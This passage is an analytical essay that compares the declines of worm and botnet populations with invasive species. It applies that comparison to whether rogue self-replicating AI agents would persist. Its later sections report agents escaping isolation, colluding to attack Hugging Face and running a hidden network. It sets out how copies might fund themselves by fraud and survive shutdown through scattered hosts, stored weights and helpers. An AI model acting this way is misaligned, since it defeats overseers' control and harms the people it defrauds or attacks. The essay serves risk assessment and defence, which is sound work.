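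The worm started again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of that day. Moore and colleagues attribute the drop from the first big outbreak to patching. Microsoft had published the patch on 26 June, more than three weeks before that outbreak, but many owners installed it only after the worm returned. In daily surveys of 10,000 of the original victims, the patched share was 32 per cent when the worm returned and then rose to 64 per cent. By 14 August it was 66 per cent in the United Kingdom and 13 per cent in China. Restarting a computer also removed the worm, but left the computer open to reinfection.

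The worm had collapsed by 20 July, but most of the infected machines were still vulnerable, and it was back within two weeks. A graph that ended on 20 July would show one of the most complete collapses on record. An ecologist would not call this decline spontaneous, because someone had programmed it into the worm.

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, and the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers' announcement, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (NANOG, 2003), reports 75,000 or more victims and a peak in the worm's traffic after about three minutes. The initial doubling rate is consistent with these figures, since it would turn one infected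 machine into about 65,000 in two minutes and 16 seconds. Almost no owner can react that fast, so the clean-up rate was close to zero and the worm stopped spreading because it had run out of machines to infect.

The Witty worm, released in March 2004, damaged the computers it ran on. It attacked security software made by Internet Security Systems and reached nearly all the computers running that software, about 12,000, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2004). CAIDA, the centre's internet-measurement group, reports that this took 30 minutes longer than Slammer had needed. Twelve hours after Witty began to spread, half the infected machines were inactive.

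At such a high spread rate, the first equation predicts that nearly every machine will stay infected. Witty's numbers fell because wrecked and patched machines, unlike cleaned ones, do not become vulnerable again. Witty wrecked the machines it lived on, much as the reindeer on St Matthew Island stripped it of lichen. But network operators were also filtering the worm's traffic and owners were patching their machines, so the twelve-hour figure does not measure how fast the worm destroyed its own habitat. Patching could not have prevented the outbreak, because the worm struck the day after the flaw became public, according to a CAIDA finding quoted by Netcraft.

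### Conficker's long decline

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, provides the best record of a slow decline. Every day, infected Windows machines checked a new list of web addresses for instructions. Early in 2009 an industry group registered or blocked those addresses and set up servers, called a sinkhole, that logged every machine that tried to connect. The operators lost most of their control over the worm and soon abandoned it, leaving a population of infected machines that nobody managed.

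Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. In every country the number of infected machines rose, levelled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. They fitted a logistic curve up to the peak and an exponential decline after it:

infected machines = He^(−γ(t − t_P))

H is the number at the peak, t_P the week of the peak and γ the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, a decline of 37 per cent a year. The slowest countries lost about 23 per cent a year and the fastest more than 50 per cent.

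| Yearly decline | Time to lose 90% | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 8.9 years | 7% |
| 37% | 4.9 years | 1% |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 0.1% |

Within five years, a population declining at the median rate would meet Simberloff and Gibbons's criterion for a collapse. But a fall of 90 per cent from a very high peak can leave a large population, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkhole began.

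No single event explains when Conficker infections peaked. The patch predated the worm, and police arrested people linked to Conficker in 2011, after the decline had begun. The peaks cluster around the last weeks of 2010, and countries where the worm had grown faster mostly peaked earlier. Asghari and colleagues infer that the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, after which clean-up gradually reduced the number of infected ones.

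They had also tried standard epidemic models, including one in which machines pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. That model fitted reasonably well, but it assumes that no machine is infected twice, and reinfection was a major problem for some companies. For some countries, several combinations of parameters fitted equally well. Their own formula avoids both problems because it only describes the curve, so we cannot tell from the constant rate of decline what removed the machines.

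Several countries had set up national centres that identify infected customers and, through their internet providers, help them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others (P = 0.54). The height of the peak depended on the general state of a country's computing. Among users of the vulnerable Windows versions, countries with high rates of software piracy had 5.5 times as many infections at the peak as countries with low rates, other things equal. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of disabling the software.

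The comparison of national centres may understate what organised clean-up can do, because some countries without a centre were also cleaning up infected machines. Finland was not on the list of countries with such initiatives, but it had notified infected customers since 2005 and has had low infection rates for years. In the Netherlands, retail internet providers' share of Conficker infections fell from 72 per cent in 2010 to 37 per cent in 2013, so their customers' machines were recovering faster than other infected machines. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a report on the Dutch programme, found that clean-up of Conficker and of spam-sending machines was better than average there, but not dramatically different from that in the comparison countries.

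Conficker also declined more slowly in many countries than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it infected, so its victims were less likely than the average user to replace their computers. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning up. Some providers may also have decided that a worm that no one was operating did not justify the cost of phoning customers.

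That decision resembles waiting for an invasive species to decline, and it has a similar weakness. In late 2014, 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6 per cent when the researchers compared the two lists day by day, which is a fairer test because addresses are reassigned. Both figures are far higher than chance would produce, since each program infected only a small percentage of users.

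If the number of infected machines had continued to fall by 37 per cent a year from one million in 2014, about 4,000 would remain in 2026, compared with more than 40,000 at 23 per cent a year. The higher figure is the better guess, because the countries that clean up slowly make up a growing share of the total.

### Mirai and its variants

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, most of which their owners had never secured. It began to spread on 1 August 2016 and infected 64,500 devices within 20 hours. At first the number of infected devices doubled about every 76 minutes, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months, mainly by monitoring 4.7 million unused IP addresses.

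The population stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September. Restarting a device removed Mirai, so a steady population depended on constant reinfection, as assumed in the first equation. In late November a new variant began to use a different flaw in home routers. This enlarged the pool of vulnerable devices, and the population reached 600,000. The German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon afterwards, and by the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 devices were still infected.

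That is a fall of 83 per cent in three months from a brief spike, or of between a half and two thirds from the September level. Three networks, in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil, lost about 69,500 infected devices between them, some 30 per cent of the worldwide decrease. The largest of the three lost 98.5 per cent of its infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some network operators intervened, though they had no direct evidence.

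By then Mirai had split into several populations. Someone had published its source code on 30 September 2016, and other people quickly set up botnets with it. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The original botnet attracted the most traffic in late September and early October, then lost its lead to two newer ones within weeks. Mirai also shut down rival infections on the devices it entered, so the variants were competing for the same hosts. As with zebra and quagga mussels, counting only the original would have shown a bust while the total was still growing. The evidence on the variants' relative sizes comes from customers of one large American internet provider, so it is only a rough guide.

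Mirai had developed from an older program called Gafgyt, parts of which were also used in Mozi, a botnet that appeared in 2019. In February 2017, police arrested the person suspected of attacking Deutsche Telekom's routers, but the arrest could not end the lineage because the code was available to anyone.

### After a takedown

In a takedown, police or companies seize the servers that control a botnet, or redirect its traffic. This stops the operators from giving orders, but it does not clean or patch the infected machines. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) explains that operators who escape prosecution may revive a botnet that a takedown left partly intact, and make it harder to disrupt the next time. Asghari and colleagues described the attempt to take over GameOver Zeus as a tug of war. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used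 to deliver other malicious software, but it was active again by November.

A botnet can also persist without its operators. In late 2023 an unknown party, perhaps Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent infected devices a program that deleted Mozi and took its place. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, although many people had described the 2023 event as the end of Mozi. That is close to the averages of 10,000 to 20,000 that earlier studies reported for 2019 and 2022, although the studies' counting methods differ somewhat. Either the 2023 program missed many devices, or the population had recovered by 2025.

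Mozi infections lasted a median of about ten hours and a mean of about 49 hours, so a population of 12,500 needs roughly 6,000 new infections a day to stay the same size. Many of these are probably the same devices being reinfected after a restart. The Hudson's zebra mussel population also stayed steady despite similar turnover.

Mozi can do this unaided because every infected device carries the program and passes it on directly. The network also has a durable core of 83 devices, or 0.02 per cent of the total, the only ones that stayed active throughout the period in which the researchers mapped Mozi's connections. Of the other devices, 71 per cent had listed them as contacts. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing such devices could break up the network, but nobody has tried it.

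The population stayed level overall and grew in Pakistan, although the researchers had expected it to shrink as people patched or discarded old devices. At one Pakistani internet provider, they recorded four infected addresses before September 2025 and 1,014 afterwards. Mozi had not changed, and the newest flaw it attacked dated from 2022. Mohammed and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people had connected old or discontinued devices that were already vulnerable. In the second equation, these connections would raise v as fast as patching lowers it.

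In their study, the abandoned Mozi botnet still accounted for about 81 per cent of the addresses that sent attacks of this type to their monitors, but only 3 per cent of the traffic. A botnet with active operators that they tracked for comparison attacked from 2,866 addresses. Mozi's devices still follow their old instructions and try to report to a web address that is currently offline, so its operators could probably regain control if they returned.

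### Why some declines take years

| Population | What checked it | Time to halve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | A date built into the program | Under an hour, until it returned in August |
| Witty, 2004 | Damage to its hosts, filtering and patching | 12 hours |
| Mirai, from November 2016 | Patching and probably other action by network operators | About five weeks |
| Conficker, from late 2010 | Owners cleaning or replacing machines | About 18 months |
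| Mozi, 2025 | A deletion program two years earlier | No fall during the year |

The declines in the table were slower where more people had to act. Nearly all of Code Red's copies stopped at once on a date set in the program. An internet provider can patch thousands of customers' routers in one operation. Conficker declined only as fast as individual owners dealt with their machines, and most had no reason to because the worm did little that they could see.

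Many owners do not know they have a vulnerable machine. The number of computers spreading Code Red rose at about eight every morning and fell in the afternoon and evening, although web servers normally run all night. Moore, Shannon and claffy suspected that many victims were office computers whose users did not realise they were running a web server. An infected camera or router is even easier to overlook because it can keep working. Its manufacturer may also have stopped issuing patches.

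### Counting infected machines

Most of these counts rely on internet addresses, which are a poor measure of the number of infected machines. Many providers periodically give customers a new address, so one machine can be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, two million addresses transmitted Code Red, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Mirai's traffic came from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, more than ninety times the peak number of infected devices.

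The error also distorts comparisons between countries. A German customer's address typically changes every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer can keep the same one for months. If each country had 1,000 infected machines, a week's records could include as many as 7,000 German addresses and about 1,000 Dutch ones.

Other errors make a population look too small. Providers and companies often put many machines behind one shared address, which is why Asghari and colleagues left India out of their study. A worm may also disable a machine before anyone detects the infection. Mikko (2004) argued in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, that the figure of 12,000 for Witty was too low, because many machines had corrupted themselves almost instantly and firewalls hid others.

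Researchers reduce the overcounting by counting over short periods. Asghari and colleagues averaged the number of addresses per hour, and Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices active at the start of each hour. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, so the total is too low, but the rate of decline will still be right if the share it misses stays about the same.

A drop in the share of infected machines that researchers can see may look like a bust. In March 2025 the number of Mozi addresses in Brazil dropped, but the number of infected devices per address was unusually high around then, so a provider may only have moved its customers behind shared addresses. Conficker's numbers in China fell sharply near the end of 2010, but Asghari and colleagues found signs that many Chinese machines had switched to a newer type of internet address that the sinkhole could not record.

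## Whether a population of rogue AI agents would fade or persist

A rogue AI population is a set of copies of an AI system that run, and may multiply, without the permission of the people responsible for them. As of early October 2026, nobody had documented one that lasted and supported itself, so there is no population curve to check for a bust. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, a few incidents, and what is known about declines in invasive species and computer worms.

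An AI agent has two parts. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developers set through training. The harness is a much smaller program that lets the model run commands and keep notes. A full copy needs both, on a machine powerful enough to run the model. Some agents instead send their requests to a model that a company hosts, and copying one of those requires copying only the harness.

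### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides replication into four abilities: getting hold of the model's weights, getting money or computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running outside human control. AISI tested the models in a closed environment, largely against simulated services.

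The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and on the hardest form of nine of them. The measure, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds once in 15 attempts scores about 50 per cent. This overstates how well a model would do with only one attempt. It is a fairer guide to a large population, which can fail nine times and still succeed if none of the failures alerts anyone.

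*RepliBench* found that AI models were good at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked how models improved on 11 of the 20 replication evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were still weakest at starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system must complete several steps in sequence undetected. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13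 per cent of the time. AISI also warned that a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), criticises earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and for understating the limits that computing power and money impose. These gaps matter here because a population that copies itself well can still run out of computers to run on.

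Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a 2026 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers told several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4, to break into another computer on a controlled network and copy themselves there. Some succeeded without human help, but the network contained planted security flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, knew of nobody who had done this outside a laboratory with a language model that runs on the machines it infects.

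The Palisade models copied themselves because researchers told them to. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. But its published scores stop at summer 2025, so they probably understate what late-2026 models can do.

### Incidents outside the tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th, for reasons METR could not establish. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),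 agents remained active in the company's own systems until 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the test runs in response to a security alert. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

The incident was a boom of a few days followed by a bust, but it is weak evidence about how a rogue population would fare, because OpenAI had started these runs and was able to stop them. People removed the last of the agents, as they had removed the malaria mosquitoes in Brazil.

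Agents also used a public wiki as a message board. NDTV's *The New Cyber Threat Is AI Agents With Too Much Power* (2026) cites a BBC report that OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits to a German wiki. Daniel Pua, a security researcher, wrote on X that agents had run a secret network for three months and survived attempts to delete it. If he is right, their activity was harder to end than the attack on Hugging Face. But one social media post is weak evidence, and agents can keep posting messages for months while their developer still pays for the machines they run on.

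In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), Oliver Sourbut, a co-author of RepliBench, distinguishes break-ins and breakouts, which have happened, from full escape, which he calls hypothetical but perhaps near. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the *AI 2027* scenario by a different writer, self-replicating rogue AIs proliferate from mid-2026. Nobody has reported that happening, but a small population could have gone unnoticed, as the water fleas of Lake Mendota did for years.

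### The argument that a rogue population would last

Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR made the main case for persistence in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Wijk was also one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. In outline, their argument has four steps:

1. The weights of a capable model get out of its developer's control, for instance through theft or open release.
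2. Copies start to run without a human in charge.
3. The copies earn money, for example by fraud, and spend it on computing power for more copies.
4. They spread across many separate sites, so that the authorities cannot easily find and close them all.

Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Their third step is what makes the population self-sustaining, and a simple formula shows how much depends on it. If a copy earns y a day, costs m a day to run, and setting up another copy costs s, a population that reinvests everything grows at the rate

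r = (y − m)/s

If each copy earns 30 a day, costs 20 a day to run and costs 100 to replicate, r is 0.1 per day and the population doubles in about a week. If earnings fall by a third, growth stops, and if they fall any further, the population can no longer pay to run all its copies.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, argues similarly in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Gulf News, 2026) that nobody can turn off an agent once it pays for its own hardware or runs on the account of someone who does not know it is there. In the same article, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei's warning concerns the size of the boom rather than the population's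 persistence, since a swarm could do billions of dollars' worth of damage in one week and be gone the next.

### The argument that people would contain it

O'Reilly's main objection is the size of the models. He argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be so conspicuous that defenders would almost certainly catch the copies before they spread out of control. He also thinks the attacks would look far less impressive on a network with even moderate monitoring.

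Size also limits speed. Sending 100 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than 13 minutes, longer than the Slammer worm needed to reach most of its victims. A population of full copies could hardly spread faster than people can respond, as Slammer did. O'Reilly's objection is weaker against agents that rent machines instead of hacking them, and it does not apply to agents that copy only a harness. Agents that copy only a harness depend on a company that hosts the model and can cut them off.

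Two other sceptics quoted by Gulf News blame the people who ran the July tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. If they are right, better security would prevent many escapes, just as border checks keep out some invasive species. But we can learn little from this about what would happen to a population that did get out.

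### Stolen access and earned income

Whether the population crashed would depend largely on the resources the copies relied on. Stolen access to computers is a stock that can be used up, like the lichen that the St Matthew reindeer exhausted, while regular earnings are a flow that is replenished.

Suppose that ten copies escape and their number doubles every ten days. They have stolen enough access to run one copy for 10,000 days, and they can earn enough each day to keep 50 copies running. They use their earnings before the stolen access.

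| Day | Copies running | Stolen access left, in days of running one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 160 | 9,250 |
| 60 | 640 | 3,330 |
| 65 | About 890 | 0 |
| 66 | 50 | 0 |

On day 60 every copy is running and a third of the stock remains. Within a week the population falls by 94 per cent, which would meet Simberloff and Gibbons's criterion for a collapse. But the remaining 50 copies can keep running indefinitely because their income has not changed, whereas with no income none would be left.

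Real stolen access would also shrink when nobody used it, because owners change passwords and remove malware from their machines. A bust would therefore be more likely and come sooner. If a population instead earned enough to cover its costs from the start, and all the copies sold the same service or defrauded the same kind of victim, each new copy would reduce what the others earned. Growth would slow early, as it did among crowded lionfish, and the population would probably level off without much overshoot.

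The evidence on income is poor and does not show that an agent could earn more than it costs to run. In RepliBench, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but AISI expected them to face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system without a person's help. Governments and cloud companies could try to stop rogue agents from renting hardware, but they would have to check the many ordinary customers who rent a few powerful machines.

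### Enemies: providers, police, patches and other AI systems

People would shut copies down when they found them. The population can grow only if each copy sets up more than one successor before that happens. This number, R, is the equivalent of the number of new cases caused by each infected animal:

R = new copies set up per day × days a copy survives

If an agent succeeds in setting up a copy once every 20 days and survives for 14, R is 0.7. A hundred such agents would set up 70 copies, which would set up 49, then 34, and the population would die out after about 330 agents in total, including the first hundred. If they survived for 30 days, R would be 1.5 and the population would grow. R is the copying rate multiplied by survival time, so the weak persistence that AISI found matters more than the models' skill at renting computers.

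Even with an R of 1.5, the line of a single escaped copy would probably die out. If copying and shutdown happen at random and at constant rates, the chance of this is two in three. With ten escaped copies, the chance that every line dies out is under 2 per cent. Repeated escapes would overcome this risk, as repeated releases do for introduced birds.

Cloud companies are potentially the strongest enemy because one company can close many accounts at once. But as Aguirre points out, they have little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. Police and banks are more likely to notice the victims of fraud. So a copy can avoid provoking a machine's owner by buying computing power instead of stealing it, but it then needs income that does not provoke someone else.

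People also tend to work harder to stop agents that are causing more damage. In the example, where each agent makes a copy every 20 days, numbers hold steady if copies survive for 20 days on average. Suppose people find and stop a copy within ten days when there are 1,000 of them, but take 40 days when there are only 100. The population will then settle somewhere between 100 and 1,000. This kind of enforcement limits a population without eliminating it, because people try less hard as the harm decreases. Internet providers had little reason to pursue Conficker once nobody was operating it.

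Patching worked against Code Red because the worm always exploited the same flaw. OpenAI says that its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several systems when safeguards are insufficient, and it expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon. If rogue agents had this ability, patching one flaw would reduce the number of vulnerable machines only until the agents found another. Defenders can use the same ability, and Sourbut describes much of cyberdefence as finding flaws at least as soon as attackers do and patching them. The outcome depends on how quickly owners install the patches, and they were slow to do so for both Code Red and Conficker.

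Other AI systems could also act as enemies by watching for rogue agents. OpenAI is spending more on automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning so that it can intervene faster. This helps prevent escapes, but a developer cannot read the reasoning of a copy running on someone else's machine. Rival rogue populations might compete for the same hosts, as Mirai's variants did, so one could decline while another grew.

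### Replacement by newer models

AI models become outdated quickly. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. After two years at that pace, a rogue population still running its original model would face systems able to handle tasks at least eight times as long as its own model could. Legitimate services would undercut its prices, and defenders would have better tools.

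Obsolescence would cause a bust only if newer systems took away something the old copies need, such as customers, who may leave for a better service. But a fraud that works on careless victims does not stop working just because a more capable model exists. Similarly, the Mozi botnet persisted although it attacked only old security flaws.

The agents could also switch to a newer model. If their notes and harness work with it, the population may continue under the same instructions with different weights. An observer who searched only for the original model would record a collapse, as would a biologist who counted only zebra mussels in a lake that quagga mussels had taken over.

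Openly released models make this easier, since anyone can run them. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by four to eight months. If the same gap held for self-replication, open models would have matched summer 2025 scores by about spring 2026. It may not hold, because AISI based its estimate on general benchmarks and found the longer gap on lengthy tasks, which are more like replication. Replacement is therefore a greater threat to a particular model than to rogue agents in general, unless developers and defenders improve faster than openly available models do.

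### Varied hosts, stored copies and human helpers

Entrenched invaders tend to have large, connected ranges or dormant stages, or to live near people who feed them. A rogue AI population could have any of these traits.

*Varied hosts.* Copies might run at ten separately managed sites, each with a 30 per cent chance of being cleared in a given month. If the sites act independently, the chance that all ten are cleared in the same month is about six in a million. If they all act on the same warning, it can be as high as 30 per cent. So the number of sites matters less than whether the people running them share information and act together. A population on rented hardware is vulnerable to being cleared all at once, because much of the world's computing relies on a few providers. One faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals worldwide, according to Gulf News.

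Copies of one model are also as uniform as a field of hybrid maize. A fault or telltale habit in one copy is likely to be in all of them, so a defence that works against one may work against the whole population. A population running on several models would not have this weakness, but some of its copies might be less capable.

A stored copy of an agent's weights costs little to keep and uses no compute. It survives better than a seed, which slowly dies in the soil, but unlike a seed, it needs a person or a running program to start it. When restarted, the agent would have lost some of its old access, and system owners would have patched some of the flaws it relied on.

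Persistence also depends on whether the model's weights were openly released. OpenAI could quarantine the weights behind the July attack because it held them. Nobody can recall an openly released model from every computer that stores it, so people could start a new population from it years after the last rogue copy stopped. This resembles repeated introduction more than dormancy, and clearing the running copies would not prevent it.

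Human helpers can supply what the tested models lacked, such as an identity that passes a bank's checks. AISI expected the identity barrier to weaken even without such help, because image-generation tools had improved after its tests. Helpers might also restart copies after a shutdown, as other people did with Mirai after its author's code became public. A helper could be a criminal who shares the proceeds or a customer who does not know what he is paying for.

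A population run by a deliberate operator is closer to an ordinary botnet than to a self-sustaining one. It would depend on the operator staying interested and free, although an arrest would end only the part that the operator controls. Help that people give unknowingly is harder to remove, but it lasts only as long as they keep the habits that provide it, as the house sparrow's decline suggests.

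### Agents that can foresee a shortage

Unlike reindeer grazing on lichen, an AI agent can estimate when its money and access will run out and change what it does before then. This could remove the delay that makes a population overshoot its resources.

In the earlier example, the agents could stop copying at 50 and keep the stolen access as a reserve. If their income failed and the access stayed valid, the reserve would keep all 50 running for 200 days. A population that did this would never boom and would give its enemies less reason to act.

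Foresight can also give an agent good reason to use its access quickly. If half the unused access lapses each month, only 1,250 of the original 10,000 days will remain after three months. An agent that expects this might run hundreds of copies for a few weeks, hoping to find a more lasting income, and then reduce their number. The population graph would look like the reindeer's, but the agents would have planned the decline.

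Restraint also has to be shared by the whole population. Suppose that 45 of the 50 copies stop multiplying and five do not. After 50 days, at the same doubling time, the five have become 160, nearly four fifths of the population, and they use up the reserve for everyone. Natural selection produces the same result in animals, and among AI agents it would favour any variation in harness or instructions that makes an agent copy itself more.

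Copies of the same model may be better at avoiding this than animals are. They reason in similar ways, so if one concludes that growth should stop, the others may reach the same conclusion without needing to trust one another. They may also all make the same mistake. It is unclear how far a scattered population would stay in agreement, particularly if the copies had different tasks or moved to different models.

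The agents also might not try to persist. Living invaders descend from ancestors that reproduced, while developers train AI agents to complete tasks, and an agent that finishes its task or judges it impossible may stop. However, AISI's 2025 account of RepliBench cited experiments in which models tried to escape human control to achieve their goals, and suggested that the main barrier to replication may be ability rather than motive. The later finding that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously is evidence against this, but only for models tested up to 2025. Once some agents do copy themselves, selection matters more than the average agent's motive, because those that stop leave no successors.

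Defenders can also plan ahead, which native species cannot do before an invader arrives. A cloud company, for example, can agree in advance on what to do when a rogue copy appears. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, constant crises caused by rogue AIs give governments a lasting reason to cooperate. A real population that did visible damage would have the same weakness. A small, quiet population would not create the same pressure.

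### Observations that would favour each outcome

Evidence up to October 2026 suggests that a population of rogue AI agents without human help would be more likely to fade than persist, because the tested models were weakest at persistence and nobody has shown that such a population can support itself. This judgement relies on results more than a year old, and it does not cover populations that people help. Measuring the quantities that the arguments depend on would provide better evidence.

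| What to observe | Favours fading | Favours persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Income and running costs | Copies live on stolen access or on the developer's machines | Earnings cover the cost of running and replacing copies |
| Successors per copy before shutdown | Fewer than one | One or more, for many generations |
| Response to a provider's clean-up | Numbers fall and stay down | Numbers recover from sites elsewhere |
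| Response to a newer model | Old copies lose their income and stop | Agents move to the new model, or another rogue population replaces them |
| Growth when resources run short | Copies go on multiplying until access runs out | Copying slows before the shortage |
| Human involvement | Copies disappear when an operator leaves | Copies continue without one, or new operators keep appearing |

Laboratories could measure some of these without releasing any agents. A closed test could run for months instead of hours, giving agents a limited budget and simulated customers while defenders remove copies at a realistic rate. This would test persistence and funding together, which *SOCK* identifies as gaps in earlier work. It would not reproduce how real banks, police or victims behave.

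Whichever model they used, researchers in a real outbreak would need to count running copies over short intervals and record which ones people had shut down. Counting accounts or internet addresses would repeat the errors that inflated early estimates of Code Red and Mirai. Researchers would also need to keep counting after the numbers fell, because Code Red and Emotet both came back, and a few quiet months after a shutdown would not show that a rogue population had died out.
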